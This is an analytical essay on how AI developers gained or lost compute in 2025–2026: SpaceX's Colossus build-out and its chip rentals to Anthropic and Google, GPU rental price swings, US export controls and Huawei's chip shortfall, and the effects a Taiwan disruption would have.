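The capacity a company adds in a year depends on how many sites it builds at once, as well as how quickly it finishes each one. Suppose a company builds one 200-megawatt site at a time and finishes each in six months. It adds 400 megawatts a year. A rival that takes 15 months to build a site of the same size, but has five under way at staggered stages, finishes one every three months and adds 800 megawatts a year.

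OpenAI's position was similar to the slower builder's, because several cloud companies were building for it at once. Its capacity rose by about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The computing equipment at SpaceXAI's two main sites grew by at most 0.44 gigawatts that year. Anthropic also benefited from a partner's construction. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic passed Colossus 1 in June 2025, after Colossus 1 had been the largest known AI data center for less than ten months, according to Epoch AI.

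The date of the comparison also makes SpaceXAI look weaker, because a company that builds in a few very large steps can look far behind just before one of them finishes. Colossus 2 added no compute between October 2025 and early April 2026, then quadrupled by mid-June. By then the two sites together had grown from about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to nearly 1.4 million. This was more than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025, although SpaceX was renting much of the capacity to other companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's total computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

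Fast construction still made a large difference to SpaceXAI. Without the first cluster at Colossus 2, it would have ended 2025 with about 357,000 H100e, and OpenAI would have had nearly five times as much compute instead of 2.7 times. SpaceXAI might have found other space for some of those chips, so the effect was probably smaller. A builder's willingness to take legal risks kept the smallest developer from falling further behind, but a leader could use the same methods to extend its lead.

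Power is therefore a weaker shared limit than memory or packaging. In 2025 and 2026 a developer could gain months on its rivals by choosing a different state, reusing a building or running turbines before their legal status was settled, but none of these choices would have increased the supply of HBM. The advantage lasts only while there are chips to install. Colossus 2's growth in 2026 required about 330,000 more Nvidia chips, so SpaceXAI depended on Nvidia's allocation however quickly it could build.

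## Rival developers renting chips from one another

SpaceX built its Colossus data centers to train Grok, its family of AI models. In May 2026 it began renting a large part of them to Anthropic, and in June it agreed to rent chips to Google as well. Both companies compete with SpaceXAI. A developer can therefore gain compute quickly during a chip shortage if a rival prefers rental income to using the chips itself.

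### What Anthropic and Google rent

Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its stock market filing that Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June, while the capacity came into use, and then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). By mid-June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, including some at Colossus 2. Anthropic planned to use them mainly to run Claude for its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

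Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The fee covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. Google was short of chips and, according to The Next Web, called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet a surge in demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses.

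Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which is about $8,360 per chip, or roughly $11.50 an hour. Anthropic's June terms work out to about $5.30 an hour, mostly because Colossus 1 holds mainly Nvidia's older Hopper chips. If Google's chips and Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 are all GB200s, Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour and Anthropic about $3.30. Survey prices cited by Epoch AI suggest that a three-year GB200 contract cost only about $1.30 per H100e-hour in August 2025.

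Anthropic then expanded its rental. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that each company filed, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, also by Cape Fear Advisors, gives Google's exit terms.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December | $920 million |
| Most the customer would pay | $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
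| End date | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under separate agreements | After December 31, 2026 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The extra $1.85 billion a month would pay for another 210,000 to 250,000 chips, assuming these are Blackwells rented at $10 to $12 an hour and the price of the original chips hasn't changed. Anthropic would then be renting the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s from SpaceX, nearly as much computing power as it had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

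### How rentals change the ranking

New chips take nine months or more to make and install. But Anthropic was due to have all the capacity in its original deal with SpaceX less than two months after announcing it, because SpaceX had already installed most of the chips. A developer's place in the queue for new chips therefore doesn't by itself determine how much compute it has.

Based on end-2025 estimates, renting all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic at that point would have brought the top developers closer together but left the smallest, SpaceXAI, further behind. Colossus 1 then held about 276,000 H100e. The deal would have raised Anthropic's total from 1.19 million to about 1.47 million H100e and reduced SpaceXAI's from 635,000 to 359,000. OpenAI would have had 1.19 times as much compute as Anthropic instead of 1.46 times, and 4.9 times as much as SpaceXAI instead of 2.7 times.

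Developers tend to rent chips to rivals when rents are high. At the price Google pays, SpaceX earns about $100,000 a year from each GPU it rents out, so any GPU it keeps for Grok has to be worth at least that much to the company. Elon Musk has said that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. He also warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

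SpaceXAI gives up compute now, but SpaceX can use the rent to build more and catch up later. From December the two fees come to about $4 billion a month, enough to cover the estimated $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2 in nine months, before electricity and other running costs. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

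### A rival's power to withhold compute

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can end Anthropic's rental with 90 days' notice. That is too short for Anthropic to have replacement chips made, so it would need to find spare capacity elsewhere. The chips it rents from SpaceX probably draw about a gigawatt, or around a fifth of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that outside forecasters expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

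SpaceX wanted this flexibility. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". On June 1 SpaceX told the US stock market regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Cape Fear Advisors explains that SpaceX was arguing it didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to publish the contracts, which gave SpaceX a reason to stress how easily it could replace Anthropic.

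That argument looked weaker by the third quarter, when a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. If SpaceX's other revenue stays the same, Anthropic and Google together will provide more than half the total from December. SpaceX could hurt a competitor by ending the Anthropic deal, but it would lose $3.1 billion a month until it rented the chips to others.

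SpaceX might also use the exit clause to raise the rent. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested this in November, and Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap (IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)). Either company can threaten to leave to get a better price, SpaceX when rents are rising and Anthropic when they are falling. In July Musk had promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), but a public promise protects Anthropic much less than a longer contract would.

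Anthropic and SpaceX have given conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic will keep renting. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives told stock analysts the contracts would not run past mid-2027. Musk first said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back. He later said that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more, and that Google also wanted more (IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026)). If the two companies expect to renegotiate, each gains from appearing not to need the other. Anthropic's plan to leave is plausible because its TPUs are due from 2027.

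### The rise in rents to October

Chip rental prices rose for most of 2026. In the spring, the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose by 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to the investor Tunguz. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

For much of the year, customers could hardly find contracts shorter than three years. Large AI labs and hyperscalers, which could borrow most easily, took nearly all the new chips on contracts of up to five years. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis as saying that so few short contracts remained that their prices became badly distorted.

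Prices peaked in October and early November. Ornn, which tracks completed rentals, recorded the falls that followed, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peak prices here are calculated from the later price and the percentage fall.

| Nvidia chip | Peak hourly rent | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
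| B200 | About $9.95, November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | About $7.80, November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |

The decline was uneven. In the week to November 28, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Price trackers also disagree about how high rents were. Ornn's price for a B300 is about 50% above the $7.19 that Faisal reported for the same month. Ornn's B200 price rose by 48% between late August and late November, according to Parekh. But Silicon Data, another tracker, found that B200 spot rents rose by only 28% from May to November, and that one- and two-year contracts had risen by 22% and 14% (钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*). These figures show the direction of prices more reliably than their exact level. Even after the reversal, a B200 cost more to rent than it had in the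 spring.

### How far rents fell in November

The Information found that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026). Other reported declines were smaller. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, said he had signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average rent. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. The 30 to 40% figure may describe the steepest discounts rather than a typical contract.

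Small customers got the clearest price cut. SpaceX reduced its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much. Small customers had been paying a premium because they had few alternatives, and the cut removed most of it.

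Musk confirmed the cut but said SpaceX's average rent was still rising. He said prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Such a split makes technical sense because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually over a fast network to train a large model. Ten clusters of 2,000 chips in different cities therefore can't easily replace one cluster of 20,000 for training, but they can serve customers just as well because each cluster can run its own copy of a finished model.

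Because SpaceX rents out chips, Musk benefits from telling people that prices are rising. SemiAnalysis also reported that buyers could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price, which suggests that supply was improving for clusters well above 5,000 chips. But Musk was looking for chips himself. In early December he asked for GB300s that were already running, so that SpaceX could serve Grok's users on them and use all its unrented capacity at Colossus 2 for training. 华尔街见闻 reports that he ruled out capacity that was only planned. A developer may value a chip that works today much more than one that arrives in three months.

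According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is declining to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s that some reports said it had already handed back. SpaceX has offered the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that is about $5 per H100e-hour. A Blackwell at $10 to $12 an hour costs about $4.00 to $4.70 per H100e-hour and uses less electricity for the same work, so Anthropic may be replacing expensive old compute with cheaper new compute. The H200s make up less than 5% of what it probably rents from SpaceX, and its total payments to SpaceX were still rising.

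Some AI startups had rented more computing capacity than they needed and were quietly looking for others to take it over, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This is evidence of weaker demand among startups, but not necessarily among frontier developers.

### Why rents fell

SemiAnalysis estimates that the new American export rules freed up about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers had been renting, enough for roughly 135,000 GB300s. But the Commerce Department issued the rules in mid-November, and Ornn's prices had already started to fall, with the B300's decline beginning about a month earlier. The rules probably deepened the decline rather than starting it, unless the companies renting out chips had anticipated them.

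New supply explains the timing better. Nvidia is working with several smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts into use, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer some of it on short leases. Parekh reports that in June JPMorgan forecast AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A company that rents out chips and expects so many newer ones to arrive has good reason to cut prices early and find customers for those it has.

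财联社 also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers. Higher interest rates make it harder for a startup to commit to several years of rent, which would explain why multi-year contracts fell so sharply. The construction delays fit the evidence less well. They leave buyers with servers they can't install, which helps explain the unsold Nvidia equipment, but they should make chips that are already running more valuable.

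Weaker demand may have contributed, but SemiAnalysis rejects it as the main cause. Rents had risen during the autumn even though Anthropic roughly halved its price per unit of text, and Nvidia and the memory makers were still reporting more demand than they could meet. The late-2026 surplus seems to have been mainly small clusters and capacity due to open in 2027, while large, ready-to-use clusters remained scarce.

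### If money becomes the only limit

If the chip shortage really ended, the effect on each developer would depend on how suppliers had been dividing the chips. Suppose developer A can spend $9 billion on chips, developer B can spend $6 billion, and the industry can supply the two with 300,000 chips in total.

| How the chips reach the developers | Price per chip | A gets | B gets | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
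| Suppliers ration them equally | $30,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | None |
| Suppliers sell to the highest bidders | $50,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 | 1.5 times |
| Supply is no longer limited | $30,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1.5 times |

In this example, the developers stay level because chips are rationed, not just because they are scarce. TSMC and the memory makers come closest to rationing. The rental market works more like an auction, so richer developers can already get around some of the rationing. If factories caught up with demand, the remaining rationing would end, and each developer's compute would depend on its budget and the price it paid.

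It isn't clear who would gain. OpenAI's expected spending on compute in 2026 was about 1.25 times Anthropic's recent annual rate, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was about 1.6 times OpenAI's by the summer. Google's and Meta's labs also belong to rich companies. The gaps between developers could therefore become wider than under rationing, and their ranking could change more quickly as revenue and investors' confidence changed.

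Cheaper compute would help some developers more than others. A 20% fall in rents would let a developer buy 25% more compute with the same money, but only on new contracts. Developers that signed five-year leases in 2026 would keep paying the old price, while Anthropic and Google could use their exit clauses to renegotiate with SpaceX. SemiAnalysis expects the revival of short leases to help newer AI labs, which had struggled to get chips at all.

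Lower rents could also reverse the transfer from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. If the rent for a Blackwell chip fell to half of Google's price, SpaceX would give up about $50,000 a year, instead of $100,000, by keeping the chip for Grok. SpaceXAI could then justify using more of its parent's chips, although SpaceX would also have less rental income to spend on new ones.

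## Chinese developers under export controls

American developers compete for a shared supply of chips, but the US government has kept Chinese developers from buying much of it. Since 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the best AI chips, HBM and the machines that make them. China's AI companies have far less compute as a result, yet in late 2026 their best published models were only a few months behind the best American ones.

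### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export controls. A company needs a license to export a controlled item. Some controls also cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can stop TSMC, as well as Nvidia, from supplying a Chinese customer. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the first two rounds of controls, and a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers the most recent.

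| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Additional controls on both |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and further controls on chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of license applications for Nvidia's H200 |
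| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |

The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump had said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an older but still powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed the policy for such licenses from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips by routing them through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

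Critics thought H200 sales to China could undo much of the effect of the earlier controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But the rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American users. To sell China three million H200s, Nvidia would have to ship six million in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

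Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. In mid-November Kress said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government had also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones.

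### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent them in another country. Renting became the more popular route after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, according to Parekh, who cites The Information. In October 2026 the South China Morning Post put China's rented overseas compute at about 1 million H100e for the year and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is about as much compute as Anthropic alone had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

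The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing controls. Morrison Foerster describes these main provisions:

1. A seller needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
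2. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a license, unless the final user or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.
3. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
4. Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't meant for a data center.

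"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 times 8), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about four of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell cabinets. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among many small sites, because the rule adds together data centers that work as a unit.

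The rule affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers abroad and has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its overseas data center plans, but it designs its own AI chips and spent $7.6 billion on capital projects in one quarter (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Controls meant to hold back all Chinese developers may therefore widen the gaps among them.

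Enforcement will depend on identifying who really uses the chips. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is already suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. Parekh lists leasing through intermediaries among the options Chinese companies still have.

### Why Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips

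If Chinese developers lose their rented Nvidia chips, they will depend mainly on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most about 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates.

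Memory limits the number of chips. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei has therefore had to combine several sources of memory:

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of the kind used in phones and laptops |
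| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids HBM, which makes it less useful. It suits the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once. To write the answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so slow memory limits its speed.

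Huawei's chips are slower mainly because US controls keep its manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC instead prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

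A designer can make up for this with larger dies, but defects spoil a larger share of them. If a process averaged one defect per 500 square millimeters, about 45% of 400-square-millimeter dies would have none, compared with 26% of 665-square-millimeter dies. This probably explains why Huawei used two dies of the smaller size in the Ascend 950 after using two of the larger size in the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies had reportedly come from TSMC. The 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, but this measure leaves out the 950's ability to do 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

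More memory alone won't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's total output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much total compute. By 2028, growing Chinese production should cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to nine times, so it would still have about 100 times as much compute. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese producers that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

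Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, and a newer design links 8,192. The larger system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance depends heavily on software that keeps closely related work on neighboring chips. That software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

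### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in operation, about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the top of it is only 13% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

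The working computing equipment at Horinger can draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, so it has about 14 times as much compute in total. Horinger cost roughly $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $32,000 for Colossus 2.

China doesn't seem to lack data centers in general. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include data centers for ordinary computing, so they don't measure AI compute, but they suggest that China is mainly short of good chips to put in its data centers.

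### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models looks much smaller. For each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

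The lag depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Of two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. These few releases give no sign that the controls have made the lag longer.

Other measures show a larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones on the length of the tasks they can complete. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so they don't show how good any closed Chinese model is.

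The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute, so access to chips isn't enough to produce a leading model.

### Why the gap in models is so much smaller

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's exaggerates the disadvantage Chinese developers have faced so far, because many of them used Nvidia chips. The chips Moonshot rented abroad were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. A single developer also needs only enough chips for its own research and training, whereas Nvidia supplies customers worldwide.

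Chinese developers also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the compute the developer would have needed to find good answers by trial and error. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for staying close behind the leader than for getting ahead.

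Parekh relays reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and that their newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that the gap with the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. By that estimate, distillation was saving Chinese developers three to six months. This is an informal guess, but the researchers are well placed to make it.

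More efficient training methods help as well, though a follower gains little just by waiting for them. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a follower three months behind would need only about 24% less than the leader did. It can save more by learning from what others publish, since it doesn't have to repeat experiments that failed. Chinese developers often publish their models, which makes it easier for them to learn from one another.

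Publishing a model also reduces the compute its developer needs to serve customers, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. A compute shortage may therefore limit how many users Chinese companies can serve directly more than it limits the quality of their best models.

The gap may also be larger than measured. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American developers typically keep a model private for two months longer than Chinese developers do, a measured gap of three months would mean an actual gap of five.

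The effects of the controls also take time to appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the remote access rule took effect, and existing data centers could keep serving Chinese customers for another three months. Models released in the second half of 2027 will be a better test of the controls, since their developers will have had to train them with fewer rented chips and less distillation. In AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), experts said the curbs would limit access to chips in the short term but give China's government more reason to speed up domestic production.

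### Whether Washington could favor one American developer

The export rules already put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule limits H200 shipments and requires that exports to China not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Senate also added the GAIN AI Act to its 2025 defense bill, which would have required chip companies to offer scarce chips to American buyers before exporting them to China, but Congress left the act out of the final law.

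Measures like these don't favor one American developer over another. If Nvidia sells less to China, it still decides which other customers get the chips. The licensed sales that Nvidia stopped in November were also too small to free up many chips.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could have a more selective effect. It lets the president require American companies to fill national defense orders before others and, in some circumstances, allocate scarce materials. Suppose Nvidia has 200,000 chips for two developers' cloud suppliers, and the government gives priority to an order of 50,000 for a military project run by the first developer. If Nvidia splits the rest equally, the first developer gets 125,000 chips and the second gets 75,000. The first developer would gain a research advantage only if it could use the project's chips for its own models. The law would also be harder to apply to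 factories in Taiwan and South Korea than to Nvidia, Micron or the American cloud companies.

The government has already tried to help one developer with electricity, by taking SpaceXAI's side in the lawsuit over its gas turbines.

The US government has also come close to cutting off an American developer from its suppliers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. He said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to choose between Anthropic and their defense contracts. The formal designation in March was narrower. Anthropic said it covered only the use of its Claude models in Pentagon contracts, which would leave suppliers free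 to sell the company chips and computing capacity.

The suppliers acted as if that reading were right. Amazon, Google and Broadcom signed their large deals with Anthropic the next month, and SpaceX, itself a large military contractor, began renting chips to Anthropic in May. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by a 2-1 vote, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, as The Next Web reported. SpaceX still expanded its rental agreement in October.

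The designation therefore doesn't seem to have reduced Anthropic's compute. A ban as broad as the one Hegseth first announced would have been far more serious, because Anthropic rents almost all its chips from companies that also sell to the military. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so their labs would keep much of their existing compute under a similar ban, though it could still stop Nvidia from selling them more chips.

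## What a disruption of Taiwan's chip production would do to relative positions

Export controls cut one group of developers off from new chips, but a long stoppage in Taiwan would cut off nearly all of them, because TSMC makes and packages most of the processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon there. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that American security officials have privately warned chip companies for years that China could cut off this supply with a blockade. Some developers control far more of the chips already running than others, so a stoppage might not preserve their current relative positions.

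### Earthquake, blockade and war

| Disruption | What stops | What could continue | Possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or power failure | Wafers and packaging at the affected plants | Exports, and factories elsewhere | Weeks to months |
| Quarantine or blockade | Some or all exports, then production as fuel and materials run out | Korean memory, Arizona wafers | Weeks to a year |
| War | Taiwan's production and shipping, and probably much of East Asia's trade | Arizona wafers | Months of fighting, then repairs |

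A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so TSMC would lose roughly three months of output if an earthquake or power failure ruined every wafer in progress but left the machines intact. Damaged machines would add to the delay. TSMC would struggle to make up the loss because it has no spare advanced wafer or packaging capacity.

A local disaster could disrupt both chip fabrication and packaging. TSMC is adding 3-nanometer factories in Tainan. It is also adding three packaging plants in nearby Chiayi, where two already operate, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, say the area is becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases.

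A blockade would threaten the factories' electricity as well as their exports. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade. If no ships got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News (2025) reported that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have about 80% of its electricity in the eighth week.

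Outside help could restore the power, but with heavy losses. In one wargame, the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys through Chinese attacks. Electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully within 20 weeks. The two sides lost hundreds of aircraft, and the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships. A Chinese bombing campaign against the grid would make recovery much harder.

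A quarantine could affect AI chips more selectively. At the CSIS event, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a blockade is an act of war under international law but a quarantine is not. China could present a quarantine as enforcement of its own laws, including laws on making or exporting chips. If inspectors stopped chips but let fuel through, the factories could keep working while finished chips piled up in Taiwan. Developers would receive a large backlog when the quarantine ended.

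Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates the wider costs of a blockade and of a war. It models each as lasting a year, although it thinks a few months of fighting is plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner.

| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP in the first year | −5.3% | −9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
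| Advanced electronics output | −60% | −75% outside China |

Bloomberg Economics considers a war or full blockade unlikely for now. Estimates of the economic damage are very uncertain. A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cut US GDP by 11%, according to MacRumors (2026).

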